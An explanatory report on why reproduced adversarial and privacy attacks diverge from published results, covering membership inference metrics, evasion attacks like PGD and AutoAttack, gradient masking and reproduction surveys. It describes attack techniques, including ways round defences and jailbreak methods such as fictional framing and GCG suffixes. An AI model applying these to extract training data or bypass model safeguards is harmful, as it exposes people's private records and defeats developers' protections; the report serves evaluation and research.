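# Why reproduced adversarial and privacy attacks give different results from the original papers

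## The attacks, their measures and what counts as reproducing them

An attack on a machine learning model is a procedure that makes a trained model give wrong or forbidden outputs, or that extracts information about the data it was trained on. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024. Papers usually report an attack's success as a percentage, such as 90% of images misclassified. People who repeat the attack, especially on other data or another kind of model, often get a different percentage, and occasionally the attack barely works.

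The same attack can work well on one model and barely beat guessing on another, even within a single paper. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed that an outsider who holds a record, such as one customer's shopping history, can query a model to work out whether it was trained on that record. They tested the attack on a model built with Google's prediction service to sort shoppers into 100 purchase styles. Of the records the attack flagged as training data, 93.5% really were. On a model built with the same service to recognise handwritten digits, the figure was 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The shopping model classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.9% of new ones, while the figures for the digit model were 98.4% and 92.8%.

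Later papers often cite these two figures as accuracy. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), wrote that the attack's "inference accuracy" falls from 93.5% to 51.7% when the model generalises well, but the original table gives precision. The confusion starts in the original paper, whose introduction gives a median "accuracy" of 94% for a quantity that the results section plots as precision. The difference between precision and accuracy is small here. Shokri and colleagues used equal numbers of training and other records, and their attack found 99.4% of the shopping model's training records, so its accuracy on that model was about 96%. On the digit model, its accuracy can't have been above roughly 53%. The attack still does much worse on the model that generalises well, but 93.5% is the wrong target for anyone trying to reproduce its accuracy.

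The two models also differ in more than how well they generalise, since one sorts purchases into 100 classes and the other sorts images into ten. The same paper has a cleaner comparison, which uses only the purchase data and a network the researchers trained themselves. The attack's accuracy was 92%, and it fell to 53% when they trained the network with a strong penalty on large parameters, a common way to keep a model from memorising.

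### Training, overfitting and shadow models

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) writes this as finding the parameters θ that minimise (1/N) Σ L(yₙ, f(xₙ; θ)), the average loss L over the N labelled records of the training set. The test set is a separate batch of records from the same population, which the developers keep out of training to check the model on unfamiliar data.

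A model overfits when it does much better on the training set than on the test set. Overfitting is usually measured by the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The gap is 34 percentage points for the shopping model above and under 6 for the digit model. Overfitting matters to membership inference because a model that has memorised its training records tends to respond differently to them than to new ones, and the attacker looks for that difference.

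Hyperparameters are settings that a person chooses before training starts, unlike parameters, which are learned during training. Shokri and colleagues trained their image classifiers with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.001 and a limit of 100 passes over the data. Attacks also have hyperparameters, and if a paper omits them, anyone reproducing the attack has to guess them.

One of these is the number of shadow models. The attacker doesn't know which records were used to train the target model (the model under attack), and so has no labelled examples for learning to recognise members of its training set. Shokri and colleagues got around this by training shadow models to imitate the target. For the purchase data they built 20, each on records that resembled the target's training data without overlapping it. Because they knew which records had gone into each shadow model,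 they could label its outputs on those records "in" and its outputs on an equal number of unused records "out". They trained a further classifier to tell the two apart, then applied it to the target's outputs.

All of this needs only black-box access, in which the attacker sends inputs and reads outputs. A white-box attacker also knows the architecture, the parameters and the training details. A reproduction that gives the attacker more or less access than the original did tests a different attack.

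### The main families of attack

An evasion attack changes an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. A common example is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system mistakes it for a speed limit sign. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make, such as a limit on how much any pixel's value can change.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who adds mislabelled messages to a spam filter's training data can make the filter accept certain spam. In the backdoor version, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data, such as a small square of white pixels, and the trained model behaves normally except on images with that square.

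Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in a model's training set. Hu and colleagues illustrate the harm with a model trained on the clinical records of people with a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns that the patient very likely has the disease.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover the training data itself, using either the finished model or gradients, the corrections that training computes from each batch of data. Gradients can be exposed in federated learning, where hospitals or phones store their data locally and send only model updates to a central server. An attacker who can read an update may be able to recover an approximate copy of the data behind it, such as a medical scan.

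The newest family of attacks targets language models through their text input. In a jailbreak, the user phrases a request so that the model gives an answer its developer meant it to refuse, for example by asking for dangerous instructions as part of a scene in a novel.

### How papers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The two often don't add up to 100%, even when they are measured in the same experiment.

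Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and an evasion attack makes it mislabel 720 of those. Robust accuracy is 18%, because the model still labels 180 of the 1,000 correctly. A paper would report a success rate of 80% if it counts only the 900 photographs the model first labeled correctly, 72% if it divides by all 1,000, and 82% if it also counts as successes the 100 that were already mislabeled. The rate is usually lower than any of these if the attack must produce one particular wrong label. Researchers must also decide which answers count as harmful when they measure jailbreaks, and how closely a recovered image must resemble the original when they measure reconstruction attacks.

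*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to give the attacker a member (a record from the training set) or a non-member (a fresh record from the same population). The attacker must say which it is. Balanced attack accuracy is the probability that the attacker is right, so random guessing scores 50%.

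Most attacks give every record a score and call it a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is then the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members wrongly flagged along with them. Balanced accuracy equals (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2. Precision is the share of flagged records that really are members.

Changing the threshold changes both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. TPR at a fixed FPR is the height of the curve at a single point. For example, TPR at 0.1% FPR is the share of members an attacker can find while wrongly labeling only one non-member in a thousand as a member.

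The counts below are invented. They all describe one attack on one model.

| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 700 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 64% | 65% |
| Strict | 20 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 67% | 50.5% |
| Very strict | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Loose, more members in the test | 3,500 of 5,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 90% | 65% |

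Joining the points for the three thresholds with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.65. One paper could truthfully report 65% balanced accuracy for this attack, another could report 90% precision, and a third could report a TPR of 0.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, which matches random guessing.

The last row shows why precision needs special care. The attack is unchanged, but members outnumber non-members five to one. At that ratio, a rule that calls every record a member finds all the members with 83% precision, without looking at the model. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found high precision alongside a high rate of false alarms in published evaluations.

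Balanced accuracy is immune to that trick, but it doesn't show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, even though the first exposes some users completely and the second is useless in practice.

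They also found the problem in a real experiment. They trained an image classifier to 92% test accuracy and ran a simple attack that calls a record a member when its loss is low. The attack found no members at an FPR of 0.1%, although its balanced accuracy of 60% looks worrying. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where membership should be most certain, it was right only 48% of the time. It was better at recognising non-members, and was right every time among the 1% with the highest loss.

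Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos, however, rely on accuracy alone, arguing that half of each test set is members and that a false alarm is as bad as a miss. This is reasonable if the two errors really are equally bad. It seems hard to defend for someone who wants to expose individual patients, because an accusation is of little use if it is wrong almost half the time.

Recent work has mostly moved towards measuring attacks at low false-positive rates (FPRs). *LeakBoost* (2026) treats the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low FPR as a primary measure and reports the AUC only as a supplement. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes an older attack, GradNorm, that looks competitive by AUC but fails at low FPR. The comparison favours the paper's own method, but Carlini and colleagues had already described the same mechanism. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*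 (2026) chooses the measure according to the use. It uses balanced accuracy when both errors are equally serious and TPR at 0.1% FPR when false alarms are especially harmful. For copyright enforcement, where missing a member is the more serious error, it measures how many non-members the attacker can rule out while missing very few members.

A 2016 paper and a 2026 reproduction of it may have no measures in common. Converting one measure into another requires the underlying counts or the full ROC curve, and many papers include neither.

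### Three kinds of reproduction

A reproduction is any attempt to obtain a published attack result again, and there are three different kinds. A re-run uses the original code, data and settings. A reimplementation uses new code in the setting the paper describes. A transfer to a new setting applies the attack to a dataset, architecture or training recipe that the paper did not use.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines three related terms. Reproducibility means consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, which a re-run tests. Generalizability is the extent to which results hold in other contexts or populations, which a transfer tests. Replicability means consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data. A reimplementation comes closest to this but only partly fits, because people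 who rewrite an attack usually download the same public dataset that the original paper used. Only the random split into members and non-members and the trained models are new. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses all three terms in its study of machine learning papers at security conferences.

A re-run fails when the released materials don't yield the published number. This is a real defect, but it is weak evidence about whether the attack works, because the cause may be a changed library version or a setting the authors left out. The Academies report that several systematic efforts to repeat computations, across a variety of fields, failed in more than half of the attempts, mainly because of insufficient detail about data, code and workflow. Some variation is also normal because training involves random choices, so it is often unrealistic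 to expect identical digits from a neural network.

A successful re-run doesn't show that the original result was correct, because, as Olszewski and colleagues point out, running faulty code again repeats its errors. If the original script accidentally counted some members as non-members, the re-run will do the same and produce exactly the same numbers.

A reimplementation can catch that sort of mistake, but when it fails to reproduce the original result, the cause is hard to identify. The new code may have a bug, the paper may have left out a step, or the original result may have been wrong, and the final percentage looks much the same in each case. The Academies' general caution that a single replication can neither confirm nor refute a claim applies here. If the original code is available, running both versions against the same trained model narrows down the cause, because any remaining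 gap must come from the attack code or the scoring.

If an attack fails to transfer to a new setting, the original result can still be correct, but the claim applies less widely. Whether that matters depends on how broad the original claim was. Shokri and colleagues called their techniques generic, which is true in the sense that anyone can run them on any classifier. But their precision was only 51.7% on handwritten digits, so the method doesn't achieve high precision on every classifier. Someone who gets 52% on a well-trained digit classifier today has therefore come close to one of the 2016 paper's own results, and hasn't contradicted the paper.

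## Re-running the original code and settings

Anyone who wants to test an attack on new data, such as hospital scans, should first try to reproduce the published result on the original data. Suppose a paper claims 90% success on a standard image set, but the attack reaches only 60% on the scans. The 30-point gap might come from the scans, or from an updated library, a wrong default setting or a badly trained target model. If a re-run on the original images gives 88%, the scans probably explain most of the gap. If it gives 62%, something is wrong with the setup, and the scans may have little to do with the gap.

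Let A be the published result, B the result of re-running the original code and settings, and C the result in the new setting. Then A − C = (A − B) + (B − C). Only B − C reflects the new data or architecture, and calculating it requires B. Even with B, the split is rough, because a faulty setup can distort results more on one dataset than on another. It's safer to get B close to A before changing anything else than to subtract the error afterwards.

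### How often released code works

A re-run needs the paper's artifact, meaning its released code, data and trained models. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest check of how often machine learning papers in security provide a usable artifact. They collected 744 papers from 2013 to 2022 from four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security). Each paper discussed machine learning, trained a model and reported a new performance figure for it. The counts below therefore cover papers on malware detectors and password-guessing tools as well as attacks on models.

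The team first read each paper for the details needed for a re-run. Of the papers, 312 described their hyperparameters fully, 165 described them partly and 267 didn't describe them at all. For training procedures, 410 papers gave full descriptions, 166 gave partial ones and 168 gave none. A typical partial description left out the number of passes over the data or the rule for stopping. Those omissions are a problem for membership inference, because the length of training affects how much the target model memorises.

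Code can fill such gaps, since a working script must contain a value for every setting. But the team could get code for only 298 of the 744 papers, even after searching the authors' websites. They then tried to run all of it.

| Outcome | S&P | USENIX | CCS | NDSS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not run | 30 | 53 | 53 | 30 | 166 |
| Ran, same results | 11 | 21 | 19 | 8 | 59 |
| Ran, different results | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
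| Ran, but lacked parameters, files or outputs | 20 | 16 | 22 | 8 | 66 |
| Papers with code | 61 | 92 | 96 | 49 | 298 |

The outcomes in each column add up to one more than the number of papers with code, so they total 302 rather than 298. This small error leads to two different percentages for how much of the code ran. Subtracting the 166 failures from 298 gives 44%, while adding up the other three outcomes gives 46%. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), which used the survey's data to test language models as artifact evaluators, quotes 46%.

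On either count, about 56% of the released code didn't run and about 20% gave the claimed results. That 20% is 59 artifacts, equal to only 8% of all the papers in the survey. Of the 70 artifacts that produced comparable results, 59 agreed with the paper and just 11 didn't. Most failed re-runs in this survey therefore produced no result to compare.

The team's time limits also affected these figures. They spent at most one hour debugging each artifact and trained each model for at most ten hours, regardless of the recommended training time. Some of the code they couldn't get working in an hour must have been fixable with more time. The ten-hour limit could weaken membership inference attacks in particular, by leaving the target model only partly trained.

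A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the claimed figure. If that margin is relative, it is generous for large percentages and strict for small ones. A claimed precision of 93.5% allows anything down to about 89%, while a claimed true-positive rate of 2% requires a result between 1.9% and 2.1%. A correct rerun of the same attack could easily fall outside that second range.

The most common obstacle was software that had changed since publication. Many authors hadn't specified library versions, and some repositories from as late as 2022 still depended on a discontinued version of TensorFlow. Other code called functions from files that the researchers hadn't uploaded. One program printed only "DONE!" when it was supposed to demonstrate a performance gain.

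Only 22% of the artifacts fixed which records went into training and testing, and only 17% included a trained model. Membership inference attacks need both. Without the split, a person re-running the attack on a trained model can't tell which guesses were correct.

### Whether artifact review helps

Some conferences now have artifact evaluation committees, which test the code behind accepted papers and award badges for what works. USENIX Security started one in 2020 and was the only one of the four conferences to have one during the survey period. Olszewski and colleagues tested whether the share of papers with code changed from 2020 onwards. A difference this large appeared in about 7% of 10,000 random shuffles of the data (p = 0.068). They concluded that the change wasn't statistically significant and that committees had yet to achieve their goals.

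That conclusion seems too strong. The test pooled all four conferences, although three had no committee, and it had only three years of data after the change. A real improvement at USENIX might therefore not have reached significance. The test also measured whether code was available, while much of a committee's work is checking that the code runs.

In the survey, USENIX artifacts that had gone through review ran more often than those that hadn't, although there were too few for a statistical test. The survey team followed the official instructions for 19 papers reviewed in 2022 and agreed with the committee's badges for 15 of them. Most of the disagreements involved packages that had changed or data that only the committee had permission to use.

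*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, covered 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023. Two of its four conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, had used artifact review committees since 2017. At ACSAC, reviewed artifacts were more likely to run than unreviewed ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 7 to 54 percentage points. At WiSec, the interval was −18 to 27 points, so the data don't show a clear benefit.

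How the artifacts are reviewed may explain this. ACSAC's reviewers spend a month exchanging problems and fixes with the authors, whereas WiSec's reviewers try the artifact and then report the outcome to the authors. But careful authors may also be more willing to submit their code, so review probably doesn't explain the whole ACSAC difference.

Even artifacts that earned a badge may not run years later. Of 22 artifacts with the highest badge, which certifies that reviewers reproduced the results, about two-thirds still ran with minor edits at most, and about a quarter didn't run. Of the 324 machine learning papers in the follow-up, 115 had artifacts, and 39% of those artifacts ran, slightly below the 44% in the earlier survey.

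### What more time and newer code change

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, allowed up to 40 hours per paper instead of one hour. They chose 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and excluded eight because they couldn't practically obtain the data or hardware. Of the other 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly.

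They succeeded at least partly with six of the seven papers that had both code and data (86%), and with 33% of those that had only data. The 86% is far higher than the 20% in the 2023 survey, but the sample was small and the standard was looser. They accepted a result if it led to the same conclusion as the original, even when the numbers differed. It's still reasonable to think the extra hours helped. Poor documentation of the code made little difference to success in their sample. Problems with the data did more harm, especially when the dataset they found online didn't match the one in the paper.

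Newer code isn't always easier to run. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, examined 104 papers from 2023 to 2026 on using language models to confirm software vulnerabilities. This is a neighbouring field, since the targets are ordinary programs, but the artifacts are recent. Fifty-nine of the papers had an artifact that was still reachable. In a sample of 18, ten completed their declared workflow. Repairing the software environment allowed only one more to finish, so outdated packages can't have been the only problem.

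The largest recent reproduction effort covered machine learning in general. For 19 days in July and August 2026, 1,221 volunteers used AI coding agents to check papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that they examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%.

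These rates are hard to interpret because participants could simplify the experiments and the judge was a program. *Reproducing ICML 2026* (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, 2026) offered early participants only $20 each in computing credit, which doesn't buy much training. The conflicting results that independent teams reached for 242 papers are more informative, and they support the National Academies' caution about relying on a single attempt.

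### How one toolkit stopped working

Surveys give little detail about what happens during a failed re-run. *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (Moulton, McCully and Hastings, 2024) describes in detail a failed attempt to repeat results from *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), which used a public toolkit called VeriGauge to compare more than 20 methods.

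Certified robustness is a guarantee against evasion attacks. If an attack fails to fool a model, a better attack might still succeed. A verifier searches for a proof that no change within the perturbation budget can alter the model's answer. The share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound. The proofs take a lot of computation, and exact ones quickly become impractical as networks grow.

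Moulton and colleagues began with a recent graphics card and a current operating system. The installation script listed packages that had become outdated or incompatible, so they found replacements by hand. One Python package contained a command written for Python 2, which stopped the installation under Python 3. The toolkit also relied on a part of TensorFlow that version 2 no longer included, and version 1 wouldn't install on Python 3.8 or later, so they installed Python 3.7 separately.

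VeriGauge then couldn't use the graphics card, because the card's supporting software was too new. The team found an older computer with a GTX 1080, the card Li, Xie and Li had used for their tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. VeriGauge used up the computer's 16 GB of memory. After the team added 64 GB of disk space as overflow, the program got further, but then it needed 18.5 GB of graphics memory and the card had only 8 GB. The team eventually ran 16 of the original tests, "more or less successfully".

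Moulton and colleagues compared five accuracy figures with the published ones. Three were within one percentage point, but the other two had dropped from 83.27% to 78% and from 35.87% to 28%. They took these gaps as evidence that the original study had a deficiency, and perhaps that the models were vulnerable to stronger attacks.

A simpler explanation is that the comparison doesn't test the certified results. Their table describes all five figures as clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, and the row labels probably refer to how each network was trained. All five reproduced figures are also whole percentages, which is what a test on 100 images would give. With so few images, the standard error would be about four points for the higher figure and five for the lower, so neither drop would be surprising. The case is good evidence that research software decays quickly, but it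 gives little reason to doubt the certified results.

### Targets that change after publication

Researchers can preserve old software, but they can't preserve a commercial language model that runs on its provider's servers. The provider can retrain the model or add filters without changing its name, so someone who repeats a jailbreak a year later may be attacking a different system. In this report, that counts as a transfer to a new setting, even if the attack code is identical.

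*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for jailbreaks, contains a likely example of a patch blocking an attack. AIM, a ready-made prompt that had become popular online, worked on the open model Vicuna but failed on every request to OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably patched the models against it. This is plausible, but AIM also failed on Llama-2, an open model that its developer can't alter on other people's computers. A prompt's failure is evidence of a patch only if the prompt used to work on the same model.

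The benchmark also tested GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request. Strings that the researchers had found using Vicuna succeeded only 4% of the time on GPT-4. Patches may not explain this result, since the researchers offered that explanation only for AIM, and GCG succeeded just 3% of the time on Llama-2. Success rates can vary widely even when no provider can change the model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published results for GCG on one version of Llama-2 that range from 23.7% to 88%.

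A useful check is to send the prompts that succeeded in the original paper to both the closed model and an open model with unchanged weights. If the prompts still work on the open model at the published rate but fail on the closed one, a change by the provider is a more likely cause. Confirming this would require the old version of the closed model, which outsiders often can't access.

### The order of work

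These steps put the cheap checks first, so that a person doesn't spend weeks training models before finding a mistake in the scoring.

1. **Isolate the code.** Run it in a container or virtual machine that holds no private data. The 2025 follow-up by Olszewski and colleagues found a repository that switched off one of the computer's security protections and never switched it back on. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a study of 509 security artifacts, many of which contained insecure code.

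2. **Pin the versions.** Record the exact version of every library, the programming language and the graphics software. If the authors didn't list them, start with versions that were current when they last changed the code before publication. Save the finished container as well as the instructions for building it, since Olszewski and colleagues found several whose instructions no longer worked.

3. **Test any released model before training a new one.** If the authors' own model gives the published number, the attack and scoring code are probably working as they did in the paper, and any later discrepancy is likely to come from training. Check that the data files match the version in the paper, too.

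4. **Recover missing settings from the code.** Look in configuration files, default values, example commands and earlier versions of the repository. The values there may differ from those in the paper, as Gundersen and colleagues found in one case. When they do, run both. For evasion attacks, begin with the settings that control the strength of the attack, such as the perturbation budget and the number of steps.

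5. **Ask the authors for checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a trained model. For membership inference, request the list of members and non-members along with it. Gundersen and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to rebuild 255 machine learning papers, in which the success rate rose from 63.5% to 84% after contact with the authors. Authors who reply may also have kept better records, so advice alone may not account for the whole increase.

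6. **Record each guess.** Write down the setting, the value chosen, the reason for it and the plausible alternatives. Then change one guess at a time and note how far the result moves. If a single unstated setting can shift the success rate from 60% to 90%, report both numbers and the setting that separates them.

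## Setting the parameters of an evasion attack

In 2018, Madry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 47.04% for their image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) reported that the best outside attack had lowered this to 44.71%. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) then reported 44.04%. All three evaluations used the same perturbation budget, but the later ones used stronger attacks.

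Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a change to the input that would have fooled the model. If a reproduction gives a higher robust accuracy than the paper, the attack's settings are the first thing to check.

### Projected gradient descent and its settings

The usual starting point is projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write each step as

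xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · g)

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, α is the step size and g is the direction of the step. Proj moves the image back within the budget if a step takes it outside. When the budget limits the change to each pixel, g is the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by α. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the budget is 8. If the pixel has reached 107, a step of 2 takes it to 109, and Proj brings it back to 108.

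The budget ε has no meaning without a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute sizes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. Common budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. These are far from equivalent, since changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74.

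Input scaling can also change the effective size of the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, is meant for pixel values from 0 to 1. If the code stores them from 0 to 255, an attack with a budget of 0.031 can barely change the image. Many models also normalise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 applied after normalisation lets the attack change each pixel value in the original image by only 2/255.

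The step size has to suit the number of steps. Very small steps may not move the image far enough before the attack ends, while very large ones can make it jump back and forth between the edges of the allowed range. Random restarts repeat the search from different starting points within that range, and the attack succeeds if any run does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, notes that using at least ten starting points has worked well in the past.

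The loss function is the quantity that the search is meant to increase. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Other losses directly use the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

The attack code should return an image that fooled the model if the search found one. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that PGD in the four most-used Python libraries returned the last image of the search, even when an earlier one had fooled the model and the last one didn't.

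### An attack that stops short of its budget

Suppose someone sets a budget of 8/255 and runs PGD for ten steps of 0.5/255, starting from the original image. No pixel can move by more than 5/255, so the attack never uses the full budget and the model looks more robust at 8/255 than it is. The program gives no warning.

A random start only partly fixes this and makes it harder to notice. If a pixel's starting offset is equally likely to be anywhere between −8/255 and 8/255, it can reach the upper limit only if it starts at 3/255 or higher, which is 5/16 of the range, or about 31%.

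Repeating the attack at several budgets exposes the mistake. The robust accuracies below are invented, and both attacks start from the original image.

| Budget | Ten steps of 0.5/255 | 100 steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76% | 75% |
| 5/255 | 58% | 55% |
| 8/255 | 58% | 44% |
| 16/255 | 58% | 13% |
| 32/255 | 58% | 0% |

The short attack produces the same images at every budget from 5/255 upwards, so the model's accuracy can't change. With a working attack, accuracy should fall as the budget grows.

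A loss curve, which plots the loss after each step, also shows this problem. In the short attack, the loss would probably still be rising at step ten. In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't increase. Here, 20 steps could cover 10/255, so the attack would reach the full budget and the success rate would jump. Pintor and colleagues automated this check with a test that records the best loss so far and warns if the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. They point to two published defences whose original tests used only seven and ten steps of PGD.

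The step size times the number of steps should at least exceed 2ε, so that a pixel that randomly starts at one end of the allowed range can reach the other. In this example, ten steps of 2/255 would be enough. They may still be too few for a good search, because the gradient changes direction and some steps undo others. Croce and Hein found that the loss in PGD with a fixed step size often levels off after a few steps, well below what a better search reaches, so a flat loss curve doesn't show that the search was good enough.

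The sweep should also include budgets so large that the attack has to succeed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can't get more than 10% right. Yet *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence with a claimed accuracy of over 60% at that budget on MNIST. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A paper at the previous year's conference reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time with a budget of 2.5, even though pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

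### Models that hide useful gradients

Even a long search can fail if the gradient doesn't point anywhere useful. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen by accident.

One cause is a model with extremely large logits. For a correct label y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where p stands for the probabilities, z for the logits, and the sum covers the wrong labels. Take a model with two classes whose correct logit is 200 higher than the other. The wrong label's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Both terms vanish and PGD stays where it is. Dividing the logits by 100 reduces the lead to 2 and the correct label's probability to 88%. The model still chooses the same label for every image, but now PGD has a direction to follow.

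Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Simply dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective. To avoid having to choose that constant, they proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

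Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the loss doesn't change.

Other models hide gradients through their design. In k-Winners-Take-All, a defence by Xiao and colleagues, each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide to the output a short distance away. Defences that round pixel values or add random noise cause related problems.

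Tramèr and colleagues describe standard remedies for these problems. If a component has no usable gradient, the attacker can run it normally but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a component is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). These methods are easy to misapply. The line Carlini changed in the 2024 defence had used BPDA where it didn't belong. The researchers then revised the defence, and he broke the new version by adding BPDA where it was missing.

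A few quick tests can detect masking. An attack that doesn't use gradients has less information than PGD, so a clearly better result from it suggests that the gradients are misleading. An attack with no limit on its budget should always succeed. Pintor and colleagues also suggest adding 100 tiny random changes to each of a few images before starting the full attack. If the loss varies by 10% or more on average, the gradient is probably too unreliable for PGD.

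### How far the settings move the result

In 2019, Brendel and colleagues measured the effect of tuning while comparing their new attack with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model, instead of working within a fixed limit on the change's size. In the full version of the experiment, they ran each attack five times at each of eight settings and kept the smallest successful change for each image.

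Using one setting instead of eight reduced the attacks' performance by only about 4%, while using one setting and one repetition reduced it by 15% to 19%. The losses were similar for all three attacks. Repetitions therefore mattered more than extra settings, at least when the one setting was well chosen for the model. Using the same setting for every model reduced the Carlini-Wagner attack's performance by a further 16%.

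When the learning rate (step size) of the Carlini-Wagner attack was off from its best value by a factor of 10, the attack's performance fell by almost 50%, and larger errors made it useless. PGD was less sensitive but also got much worse when its steps were too small. The new attack lost less than 15% of its performance when its main setting was off by a factor of 100.

The study scored the Carlini-Wagner attack by the median size of the change it needed to make to an image, so a 50% loss doesn't mean that the attack fooled half as many images. The researchers also had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of older attacks, although they tested up to 96 settings for the Carlini-Wagner attack in their main comparison. Still, if a paper omits the learning rate and the number of repetitions, it isn't surprising for a reimplementation's results to differ by 15% or more.

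### AutoAttack and the case for fixed settings

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that users don't have to set these parameters by hand. It's based on a version of PGD called Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

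AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a version of the DLR loss, aimed at nine different wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that fools the model, also aimed at nine labels.
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The first three of the four attacks use 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every dataset and model, so two people who run the same version of the attacks on the same model should get almost the same result.

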